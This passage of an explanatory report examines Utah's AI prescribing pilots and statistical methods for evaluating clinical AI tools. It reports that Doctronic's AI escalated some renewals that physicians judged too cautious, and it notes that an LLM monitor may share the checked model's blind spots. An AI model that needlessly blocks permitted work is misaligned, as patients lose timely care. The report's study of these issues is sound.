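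The state has since changed the rule, and Fortune's figure of 250 per category now describes it better. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the office has approved the move.

This change closes a serious gap. Under the original rule, the AI could have started renewing blood thinners without prior review after physicians had checked renewals for 250 patients, even if most of those renewals were for statins and blood pressure tablets and hardly any were for blood thinners. If the new groups match the nine classes in the formulary, physicians will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals in advance before the last group can advance. A group can still contain very different drugs. The class that prevents clots, for example,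 includes both aspirin and rivaroxaban, so many of its 250 cases could be aspirin renewals.

### Gates without pass marks

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure at each stage but sets no pass marks. During prior review, the company measures how many requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many renewals reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. In the next stage, it also measures how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Once sampling begins, it also measures patient satisfaction and speed.

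Of these, only physicians' agreement is direct evidence of whether the AI made the right decision. A high approval rate could even be a bad sign, and patients may be satisfied with a renewal they should not have received.

The Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical licensing board that Doctronic must show consistent safety before physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance. Because this standard has no numerical threshold, officials have to decide what counts as consistent safety after they have seen the results. They can then consider how serious each disagreement between Doctronic and a physician was, which a percentage would not show. But they can also accept a result that a stricter rule would have rejected, and they may be tempted to if they want the pilot to succeed.

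Doctronic also uses another language model to check every conversation for unsafe or inconsistent advice. Once sampling begins, this model will be the only reviewer of at least 90% of renewals. It may catch many errors, but it could miss the same problems as the model it is checking.

### What physicians made of the AI's decisions

In May 2026 Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations to renew. In the remaining 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious.

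For every 1,000 cases, these percentages work out roughly as follows.

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Renew | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

An unnecessary escalation takes some of the patient's time and a few minutes of a physician's. The 65 disputed renewals, about one in 11 of the AI's approvals, are more worrying because without prior review the AI would have sent them to a pharmacy before any physician noticed the missing information.

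Many of those renewals might have been harmless. Doctronic graded its disagreements with physicians on a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed none of the reported cases above "minor-to-moderate risk". The office had also received no reports of serious safety incidents. This is reassuring about the pilot as it then ran, but physicians had approved every renewal, so it provides little evidence about how patients would fare without physician approval. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

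The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later stages. It had heard anecdotes about the service's 24-hour availability, support for several languages and thorough questions. Some pharmacists found the service convenient when a patient's prescription needed a new authorisation.

Fierce Healthcare points out that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the judgements behind the May figures, and that the sample was small. The physicians based their decisions on information the AI had gathered, so if the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, for example, they might not have known about it. The state has started an independent review.

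The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, presents the results more favorably, reporting that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors disagree about 9% of requests, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to agree with either of them much more than 91% of the time.

An AI can agree with doctors as often as they agree with each other and still make different mistakes. Doctors might disagree mainly about close calls, such as whether a potassium test from 13 months ago is recent enough. The AI might also differ on some close calls, but occasionally approve a renewal that both doctors would refuse. A useful comparison would therefore separate cases in which one doctor disagreed with the AI from cases in which both did.

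### 2,317 requests and the company's 97%

In October 2026, KUER, a public radio station in Utah, and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project reported that the service had received 2,317 requests and that the AI had completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 cases with safety concerns, both reviewers disagreed with the AI.

Doctronic's own figure is 97%. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, because they can have different denominators. Thirteen cases are 0.6% of all 2,317 requests but a little over 2% of 600. If the company's 97% refers to agreement on completed requests, there were up to 18 disagreements, close to the journalists' 13. The state's 91% may be lower because it includes every case in which a physician wanted more information, however small the danger.

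None of these percentages shows how well the service works for everyone who tries it. The AI completed only about a quarter of the requests, whereas it recommended renewal for 72% in the May data. The May figures may cover only requests that reached a decision, while the larger total may include people who gave up, failed an identity check or wanted a drug outside the formulary. Turning them away may have been safe, but a main argument for the pilot is that it helps people who would otherwise run out of medicine, and it probably did little for many of those whose requests it didn't complete.

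### The licensing board's call for suspension

In April 2026, most members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot. They objected to its design and to their exclusion from its planning. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and new interactions. Patients who keep renewing a drug without this review could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

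The board's chair, Alan Smith, is a physician and a pharmacist. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he pointed to blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He often finds that a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

Officials replied that the pilot met the ordinary standard of care while physicians approved every renewal, and that patients had to see a physician at regular intervals. They denied any financial interest in the result. They also criticised the board members for writing their letter outside a public meeting, which they believed went against the intent of Utah's open meetings law.

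The state's main argument was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it will no longer apply once prior review ends. The board was mostly worried about what the pilot would become. Prior review cannot resolve that worry, but the data from it can help, and suspending the pilot would have stopped the state from collecting more.

The board also compared the AI with an ideal doctor. An AI that asks every patient about side effects may be better than a rushed doctor, even if it is worse than Smith.

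The board's complaint about consultation was stronger. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic described the pilot as a chance for the state medical board to learn and write suitable policies, and promised to share the results with the board. But the board heard about the agreement only after the service was live.

Since then, the board has set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office. Officials have also asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals.

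### Whether a renewal should require the full record

Another dispute is about how much patient information the AI should have before it renews a drug. Unlike the prescription history in Surescripts, a full medical record can show falling kidney function, low blood pressure, a pregnancy, an allergic reaction or a specialist's note to stop the drug.

In its memorandum of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that information from a patient's full record matters most in treating long-term conditions, which is the purpose of Doctronic's service. But the office argued that emergency doctors and telehealth companies often prescribe without the full record too. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A strict rule for Doctronic would therefore hold AI to a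 higher standard than several existing services.

The office conceded that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Emergency refills are also meant to last only until the patient reaches her doctor, but a patient might use Doctronic several times in a row.

The office considered three options:

- Option A would allow an AI renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record from another provider, or if the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment with a Doctronic clinician, after which Doctronic would keep its own record.
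- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one of these steps on the patient's first or second visit and to record the reason if the patient declined. The patient could still get a renewal.
- Option C would leave the pilot unchanged.

The office chose Option B because it feared that Option A would keep out too many people, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. This figure overstates the problem, because Option A would have let those people use the service after a free telehealth appointment. A better objection to Option A is that the appointments would have delayed some renewals and taken up clinicians' time.

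The office also argued that records would add little safety because the formulary already excluded the drugs that most depend on them, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is hard to reconcile with the same memorandum's conditions, under which the AI needs laboratory results before renewing certain blood thinners and diuretics. The formulary also includes lisinopril, and patients taking it need regular blood tests. The office also offered the reassurance that physicians check every renewal, but this applies only during prior review.

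The office cited an estimate that Americans' failure to take their medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since many people stop for reasons unrelated to renewals.

Option B makes more sense as a way to learn. If patients decline to share their records mainly because they have no previous doctor, the state needs a different remedy than if they decline because they want privacy. However, patients who share their records will probably differ in other ways from those who don't, so comparing how the two groups fare will not, on its own, show whether the records made renewals safer.

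### Conditions for particular drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised several drugs on the list. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed these safeguards in the same memorandum.

| Medicine | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and other heart-rhythm drugs | Remove from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, interacting drugs and invasive procedures, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the initial fill to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90, and physician review twice a year after that |
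| Prednisone and other corticosteroids | Ban AI renewal of short tapering courses. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test of kidney function and body salts within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Under these conditions, the 78-year-old woman's first fill of rivaroxaban would last 30 days instead of 90. The AI would ask her specifically about anti-inflammatory painkillers, so she would be more likely to mention the ibuprofen she bought at the supermarket. If she did, a physician would take over. Doctronic would need a current test of her kidney function. Her dose could still be wrong if the calculation used her old weight, but the physician visit at day 90 would give someone a chance to notice.

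Rules like these can be more useful than a general record-keeping requirement because they require the facts relevant to each drug's dangers. But they protect patients only if the list of drugs is complete. The safeguards do not name ticagrelor, another drug that prevents clots, although it was on the original formulary. Furosemide and hydrochlorothiazide, two diuretics that can also disturb the body's salts, are not named either.

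Officials later told the licensing board that they had improved the requirements for records and clarified the process for certain drugs. The office's public summary of the contract changes mentions only the new rule for advancing by medication group and the removal of flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines, so it is unclear whether the other drug conditions now bind Doctronic.

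### How the later pilots differ

The later prescribing pilots cover narrower tasks or start with safer drugs, and two of them have numerical gates.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals for many conditions | Psychiatric renewals | Renewals for long-term conditions | First-time acne prescriptions |
| Formulary | About 190 drugs | Maintenance drugs such as antidepressants | About 148 drugs, starting with lower-risk ones | Eight creams and gels |
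| Prior review | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | First 250 requests | All refills at first | First 100 patients |
| Later review | All renewals for the next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Review after the fact | Next 400 patients weekly, then at least 10% a month |
| Gate | No fixed agreement rate; state approval | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% | Written state approval | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

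Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric medicines that patients already take. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The standard rises when prior review ends, which makes sense because mistakes can then reach patients. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would have failed both tests, if the two companies count agreement the same way.

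Legion's AI may not renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must also hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The handoff rule is sensible but depends on what patients disclose. Someone who is becoming manic may feel unusually well and give reassuring answers to every question.

Utah announced the August AI pilot in October 2026. It closely resembles Doctronic's pilot, so the differences show what officials would now change. According to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the state pointed to a formulary arranged by risk, better links to patients' records, clearer liability terms and outside evaluation. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the service is only for stable adults and screens for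 drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts.

Starting with lower-risk drugs reduces the harm from early mistakes. But good results with those drugs provide limited evidence about riskier ones, so the state would need to check each risk group separately before reducing review.

**Nolla Health.** Nolla's AI has a harder task because it has to diagnose the patient as well as choose a drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes how patients scan their faces with an app and fill in their medical history. The software grades the acne, considers the patient's health and picks a treatment. The app costs about $5 a month, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical visit to a dermatologist.

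The acne drugs in Nolla's pilot are much safer than many on Doctronic's list. Nolla's chief executive expects the most likely side effects to be redness, dryness and peeling. The AI may not prescribe pills, and it must block patients or escalate their cases if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne. A wrong choice of acne gel is usually easy to reverse, but a wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed before anyone notices. Nolla's pilot may therefore be less dangerous than Doctronic's, even though Nolla's AI makes the original diagnosis.

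HealthDay reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients, but the state says two independent physicians must approve them. The state also expects the 95% agreement to hold "across hundreds of cases" before Nolla advances. That seems inconsistent with a first stage of 100 patients, unless many of them receive several prescriptions.

The separate rule on hard stops is valuable because an agreement rate counts a dispute over two similar gels the same as a failure to notice that a patient is pregnant. Under Nolla's gate, the AI could still advance after a few disputes over gels, but not after missing a pregnancy.

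Nolla's pilot can also return to an earlier stage. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Doctronic's original agreement has no such automatic return, though state officials can choose to cancel the pilot.

The state also approved a pilot by Expect Fitness that does not involve prescribing drugs. The company's software uses patients' questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft pelvic floor exercise plans, which physical therapists review at first.

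### Who checks, and how far the programme may grow

Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. These steps respond to the board's complaint that nobody had consulted it. The oversight also means that, unlike Doctronic's May results, the reviews won't rely entirely on company physicians to judge their employer's product.

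Utah has also set up a network of outside evaluators. Mark Sendak, who runs the health AI company Vega Health, told reporters that the evaluators would assess products independently. He sits on the state's advisory group for AI in healthcare, so the evaluators may be more independent of the companies than of the state.

In a JAMA Health Forum commentary described by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law on the same advisory group, warned about growth in scope. Doctronic's agreement limits such growth by restricting the company to the listed drugs and the services in its proposal. The director of the state's AI office can amend the proposal in writing, in consultation with the licensing division.

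The programme expanded from renewals to first-time prescriptions in nine months. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Utah's two largest health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, have signed agreements that let their departments propose pilots, though the state would still have to approve each one.

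A new company must start again with prior review, but Doctronic's agreement does not require this for a new version of its software. Doctronic plans to train the AI on clinical outcomes and regularly update its guidelines and safety settings. Physicians might therefore approve 250 renewals by one version, and patients might later receive unsupervised renewals from another.

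## What a number of reviewed cases can prove

Utah's pilots relax human review after a set number of cases, such as 250 renewals or 100 acne patients. Whether that number is large enough depends on how rare the errors are and how much harm they do. Much of the answer follows from basic probability, and a record with no errors is often less reassuring than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose physicians review n renewals and find no serious errors. The tool may still make such errors, but too rarely for one to have appeared yet. If its true rate of serious errors is p, the chance that one renewal is free of them is 1 − p, and the chance that all n renewals are free of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

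(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The upper limit on the rate of serious errors is 1.2% after 250 clean reviews and 0.3% after 1,000. For a service that handles 5,000 renewals, those rates would mean 60 and 15 serious errors. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were above 1.2%, all 250 reviews would be clean less than 5% of the time. If the physicians find one serious error among the 250, the limit rises to about 1.9%.

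The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error, that future patients resemble past ones, and that the software stays the same. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the rate could still be 2.4% after 250 reviews that find none.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose an official compares a new tool that has 250 clean reviews with an older one known to make serious errors in 1% of cases. Using the new tool's upper limit of 1.2% would favour the older tool, although the new one is probably safer. The paper recommends combining the reviews with earlier evidence and considering the full range of plausible rates. If evidence from a similar tool is given the weight of 100 cases with one serious error, adding 250 clean reviews gives an estimate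 of 1 in 350, or about 0.3%.

That is a better way to choose between tools, but someone has to decide which earlier evidence counts, and a company would naturally prefer the most favorable evidence. The rule of three has an advantage as a gate because it leaves less to argue about.

### How luck affects a gate

An agreement gate has a different weakness, since chance can let a mediocre tool pass or a good one fail. Suppose the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases, roughly the standard for Nolla's acne pilot. The binomial distribution gives the chance of passing.

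| True agreement rate | Chance of passing |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 6% |
| 93% | 29% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |
| 98% | 98% |

The gate stops most tools that are clearly below standard, but it does not reliably distinguish a tool with a true rate of 93% from one with a true rate of 95%. A tool at exactly 95% fails 38% of the time. With 400 cases and the same 95% standard, the chance that a 93% tool passes falls from 29% to about 7%.

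A gate also needs a rule about repeat attempts. If a company can retry with a new batch of 100 cases each time, a tool with 90% agreement has a 26% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company might honestly believe it had fixed the problem between attempts.

### What a 10% sample misses

Once prior review ends, physicians may see only a sample of renewals. Suppose a tool makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals and handles 5,000 renewals. It will make about five serious errors. If physicians review a random 10%, they see 500 renewals, and the chance that at least one contains a serious error is:

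1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39%

So the sample will more often than not contain no errors, and physicians may conclude that nothing is wrong. With a 5% sample, the chance of seeing an error is only 22%. To have a 95% chance, physicians would need to review about 3,000 renewals. At a 10% sampling rate, that means waiting for 30,000 renewals.

A clinic can catch more serious errors with the same effort if it knows which renewals are riskiest. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 renewals are for blood thinners, and four of the five serious errors are among them. Reviewing all 500 takes as long as reviewing a random 10%, and gives physicians the chance to catch all four. But they would miss the fifth, along with any danger nobody predicted, so it makes sense to review a small random sample as well.

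### Common drugs can hide rare dangers

Suppose physicians review 1,000 renewals, 950 for statins and blood pressure tablets and 50 for blood thinners. They disagree with the AI about 10 of the first group and 8 of the second. Overall agreement is 98.2%, which would meet a 98% threshold, even though agreement on blood thinners is only 84%.

Utah's newer rule for Doctronic, which requires 250 prescriptions in each drug group, makes this less likely. But if 230 of the 250 reviews in the group that prevents clots are for aspirin, at most 20 concern rivaroxaban. Even if all 20 are clean, they leave room for a serious error rate of 14%. (With so few cases, the exact formula is better than the rule of three.)

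The same problem arises with uncommon types of patient. A tool may handle rivaroxaban well in general and still fail for people who weigh under 50 kg. Nobody can require 250 reviews for every combination of drug and patient type, so for the most dangerous combinations it may be better to send every case to a physician than to wait until enough cases have been reviewed.

### Harm that comes later

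A count of how often physicians agree with the AI when they review renewals doesn't capture harm that may appear months later. For example, a patient might renew an anti-inflammatory painkiller every 90 days while her kidney function slowly falls. The AI and the physician might agree on each renewal because neither has seen a recent blood test. After a year, the count would include four agreements even though the patient had developed kidney disease.

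Finding this problem requires following patients after the renewal, through later blood tests, hospital admissions and deaths, and comparing them with similar patients who did not use the tool. More reviews of the same kind won't find it. Suppose 2% of people on a blood thinner have a serious bleed each year, however carefully doctors prescribe it. Among 1,000 patients, about five will bleed within three months of a renewal. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether five bleeds are a sign of danger or the usual number.

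### Silent running

Before anyone acts on a tool's output, a clinic can run it silently on live records. For a program that looks for falling kidney function, the clinic could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the software version, the threshold for a flag and the length of the test.
2. Connect the program to live records, but send its flags only to someone who is not treating the patients.
3. Record how many flags arrive, how late they are and how often data are missing.
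4. Compare the flags with later test results, and check a sample of patients whom the program did not flag.
5. Fix any faults, then repeat the test on new patients.

A Toronto children's hospital found the fifth step essential. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI model that reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which infants will need surgery for a blockage. On old records, its AUC was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, it labelled every kidney as obstructed and its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing.

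The researchers first suspected that the low AUC came from differences in the new patients, who were younger and more often had the blocked kidney on the right side. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new images were PNG files. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model, and it reached an AUC of 0.91 in a silent test on another 202 patients.

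Prescribing software could fail in the same mundane way. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre, a result of 1.0 becomes 88, and a program that expects the old unit will classify the patient as having almost no kidney function. The first day of silent running would probably reveal this fault, which tests on records from before the change would miss.

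Silent tests can still be too small. Kwong and colleagues checked whether the retrained model was fair to different groups and reported that it found 100% of the obstructed kidneys in girls, but there were only six. That result is compatible with a model that misses up to 39% of such cases.

Silent trials also lack agreed standards. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found that teams ran these trials very differently, and that some used measures with no clinical value. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review and of the Toronto study, wants silent trials to become mandatory. She leads a project to write guidance for them, which McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*. Mark Sendak, one of her co-authors there, also advises Utah on medical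 AI.

A tool that renews prescriptions is harder to test silently than one that searches records. Doctronic's chatbot asks patients questions, and it can't do that while hidden. A clinic could give it answers a nurse had collected, but this would not show whether the chatbot asks good questions.

Silent running also carries some risk to patients. In the earlier Nairobi study, a patient died after a hidden version of AI Consult had raised red alerts. Before starting a silent run, a clinic should decide whether someone will watch for emergencies and warn clinicians if necessary.

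Above all, a silent test cannot show how clinicians respond to the output, because they don't see it. In the later Nairobi trial, experts judged most of AI Consult's red alerts to be sound, which a silent test would also have found. But Agweyu and colleagues report that the experts also judged clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the alerts to be unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The clinic could learn that only by showing clinicians the alerts.

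### Small live studies and DECIDE-AI

The next step is to let a few clinicians use the tool and watch closely what happens. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents the DECIDE-AI guideline for such studies, developed through two rounds of consultation with more than 100 experts in each round. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones.

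*AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints a checklist that includes an item for describing the patients, the current standard practice, the intended users, and where the tool fits into care. Writing this description can expose a vague plan. A clinic testing a renewal tool, for example, would have to say whether a pharmacist or a doctor will read its drafts, and what either of them does now without it.

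The clinic might then have three clinicians use the tool for 200 renewals over a month. It could record how long they spend on each draft, how often they change the drafts, whether they open the patient's record first, and what errors they catch. When they ignore a warning, it could ask them why. Based on the results, the clinic might move a button or drop a useless alert before more people use the tool.

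DECIDE-AI also suits simpler software that doesn't use AI. *Development, Implementation, and Assessment of a Computer Decision Support System* describes a rule-based tool for managing the blood thinner warfarin. The tool's developers followed DECIDE-AI.

Reviewers can also use the guideline as a checklist for other people's studies. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* started with 5,987 citations, found six eligible studies, and counted how many of the AI items each addressed.

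DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline, so following it does not make a study's results reliable. It also doesn't require a comparison group. If none of the 200 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.5%, using the rule of three for a 95% confidence limit.

### Releasing a tool in random order

A group of practices can find out whether patients do better with the tool by deciding at random who gets it. In a parallel cluster trial, half of the practices (or clinicians, as in Nairobi) use the tool and half do not. In a stepped-wedge trial, every practice starts without the tool and switches to it in random order. Campbell, Hemming and Taljaard (2019), in *The stepped wedge cluster randomised trial*, explain that no practice switches back during the trial. PRISMATIC, the Welsh trial of risk scores, used the stepped-wedge design.

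Eight practices could follow this schedule:

| Practices | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 | Months 10–12 | Months 13–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| C and D | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| E and F | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool | Tool |
| G and H | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Tool |

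*Increasing the feasibility, impact, and equity of the Medicare Annual Wellness Visit*, a protocol for a trial without AI, has a similar schedule for 24 American practices in four groups of six.

Suppose the eight practices want to know whether the tool reduces the share of patients on lisinopril who are overdue for a blood test. At the start, 20% are overdue. The tool has no effect, but unknown to the researchers, a local laboratory has begun sending patients reminders, which lowers the share by two percentage points every three months in all practices.

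Averaging across the whole trial is misleading because more of the tool's periods come late, after the reminders have had time to work. On average, 18% of patients are overdue in periods of usual care and 14% in periods with the tool, so the tool appears to help. But in months 7–9, when practices A to D have the tool and E to H do not, 16% of patients are overdue in both groups. A proper analysis relies heavily on comparisons within the same period, like this one.

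A stepped-wedge trial makes most sense when the practices intend to adopt the tool anyway. They often cannot all install it at once, so some must wait, and choosing the order at random takes little extra effort. If there is real doubt about the tool's safety, a parallel trial is better, because half of the practices stay without the tool until the results are in. A parallel trial is also easier to analyse.

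Either design needs many practices, because patients at the same practice tend to have similar results. In a parallel trial, the effective number of patients is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per practice and ρ measures how similar results are within a practice. With eight practices, 1,000 patients at each and a ρ of just 0.01, 8,000 patients provide about as much information as 730 independent ones. A stepped-wedge trial can recover some of the lost information because each practice also serves as its own comparison. The Nairobi trial avoided much of the loss by randomising about 100 clinicians with around 90 patients each, and its planners divided the number of patients by only 1.5.

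A service that patients use directly, like Doctronic's, could randomise individual requests, since it has no practices to randomise. It could send a random half of eligible requests to a physician and let the AI handle the rest, then compare how many patients in each group run out of medicine or are admitted to hospital.

Randomised studies can reveal effects that no accuracy test would. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a trial of software that searched patients' records for signs of dementia. Clinics that received only the software's flags diagnosed new dementia in 10.3% of patients, compared with 12.4% in clinics without the software, a difference that could be due to chance. In clinics that combined the flags with a patient questionnaire, the figure was 15.4%. The flags seem to have helped only when the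 clinic had an obvious next step.

Jain and colleagues found only ten evaluations of AI decision support in real primary care published from 2011 to 2025, six of them randomised. Two of the trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit.

### Sequential monitoring

A clinic that checks results as they arrive can stop a dangerous tool early, but repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If there is no real difference between two groups, a single test at the usual 5% standard has a 5% chance of finding one anyway. Testing five times as the data accumulate raises that chance to about 14%. The clinic therefore needs a stopping boundary, set in advance, that accounts for the repeated tests.

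Suppose a clinic would accept serious errors in 0.2% of renewals but not in 1%. It can keep a running score, starting at zero, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Each clean review subtracts 1 point, and each serious error adds 200. An error counts for much more because it is five times as likely at the 1% rate as at the 0.2% rate, while a clean review is only slightly less likely at the 1% rate.

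The clinic stops using the tool if the score reaches +366 and may reduce its review if the score reaches −366. With these boundaries, the clinic has about a 5% chance of stopping a tool whose error rate is 0.2% and about a 5% chance of passing one whose error rate is 1%.

A tool with no serious errors would pass after 366 reviews. The clinic would stop the tool if a second error came within the first 36 renewals, or a third within the first 237. The clinic may therefore stop a bad tool long before it reaches a gate at 250.

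After the tool passes, the clinic can restart the score and never let it fall below zero. Otherwise, 2,000 clean renewals could push the score so far below zero that an update that made the tool dangerous could go unnoticed for months. Scott and colleagues suggest monitoring of this general kind, with acceptable bounds for a tool's accuracy or for later outcomes such as deaths.

A serious event, such as a single death that the tool may have caused, should lead to an immediate review without waiting for a score. In the Nairobi trial, researchers had to report serious events to an independent safety board within 48 hours. The board also reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. Agweyu and colleagues set no formal rule for stopping early if the tool proved effective, because AI Consult only advised clinicians. A tool that renews prescriptions on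 its own has a stronger need for fixed stopping rules, at least for harm.

### What a small clinic can afford

The estimates below assume that a clinician needs three minutes to review a renewal and five minutes to compare an AI output with a patient's chart. They are rough, but they show which methods a small clinic could manage by itself.

| Method | What the clinic does | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
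| Counting clean reviews | Reviews 250 renewals | 12.5 hours |
| Silent running | Checks 250 hidden outputs against charts | 21 hours, plus the data connection and any approvals |
| Small live study | Logs and checks 200 uses, then interviews staff | 17 hours, plus several days to analyse and write up |
| Randomised release | Joins a network, follows its schedule and shares data | A few hours a month, and a wait of up to a year for the tool |
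| Sequential monitoring | Updates a score after each review | Almost nothing beyond the reviews |

The approval needed to run an AI tool silently varies. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS evaluation that local governance teams could approve as a service evaluation, because the AI's output was hidden and could not affect care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* advises that a silent study in the United States typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, but the ethics board must first assess whether the tool is a medical device. A small clinic may have no ethics board, in which case it would need to use another organisation's.

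A small clinic should not try to run a randomised trial alone. Running the language model in the Nairobi trial cost only four cents per patient, or about $190 for everyone in the AI group. But the researchers also screened 17,626 patients, telephoned participants on days 3 and 14, and had a panel of six family physicians judge the outcomes.

Time is also a constraint. A clinic that handles ten renewals each weekday will reach 250 in five weeks but need more than a year to reach 3,000. Ten such clinics could reach 3,000 in about six weeks by pooling their results, as long as they use the same version of the tool and the same definition of a serious error.

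### Are trials too slow for software?

Developers often object that the software tested in a trial is obsolete by the time the results are published. The Nairobi trial partly supports this objection. It tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and much stronger models were available when its results appeared in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their results describe the tool at one moment and that newer models are likely to do better.

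But the trial enrolled 9,691 patients in only 12 weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards. A health system that ran a similar trial for its own use could act on the results without waiting for a journal to publish them. A clinic could also choose outcomes it already records, such as overdue blood tests, and avoid most of the telephone calls.

Some findings also still apply after the model is updated. If clinicians ignore most alerts, or a clinic has nobody to follow up its flags, a better model may not help much. Other findings, such as how often the model confuses two drugs, need to be measured again after an update. For those, a service could permanently send a small random share of requests to physicians, to compare each new version with ordinary care.

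The objection also applies to the gates. If a company updates its AI every month and physicians review 100 renewals of each version, even a clean record can't bring the upper limit on any one version's rate of serious errors below 3%. Anyone who combines versions to reach 1,000 clean reviews is assuming that the updates changed nothing important. A company can't reasonably make that assumption for its gate and also argue that its software changes too quickly for a trial.

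Speed doesn't fully explain the lack of trials. HealthDay (2026) reported a University of Toronto study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated just three of them for clinical effectiveness.

The developers' objection is strongest for rare harms, because few developers would freeze their software for a trial of more than 100,000 patients. A trial of a few thousand can still rule out large harms, but detecting rarer ones depends on following patients across many clinics after the tool is released.

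## When a clinician checks the AI's output

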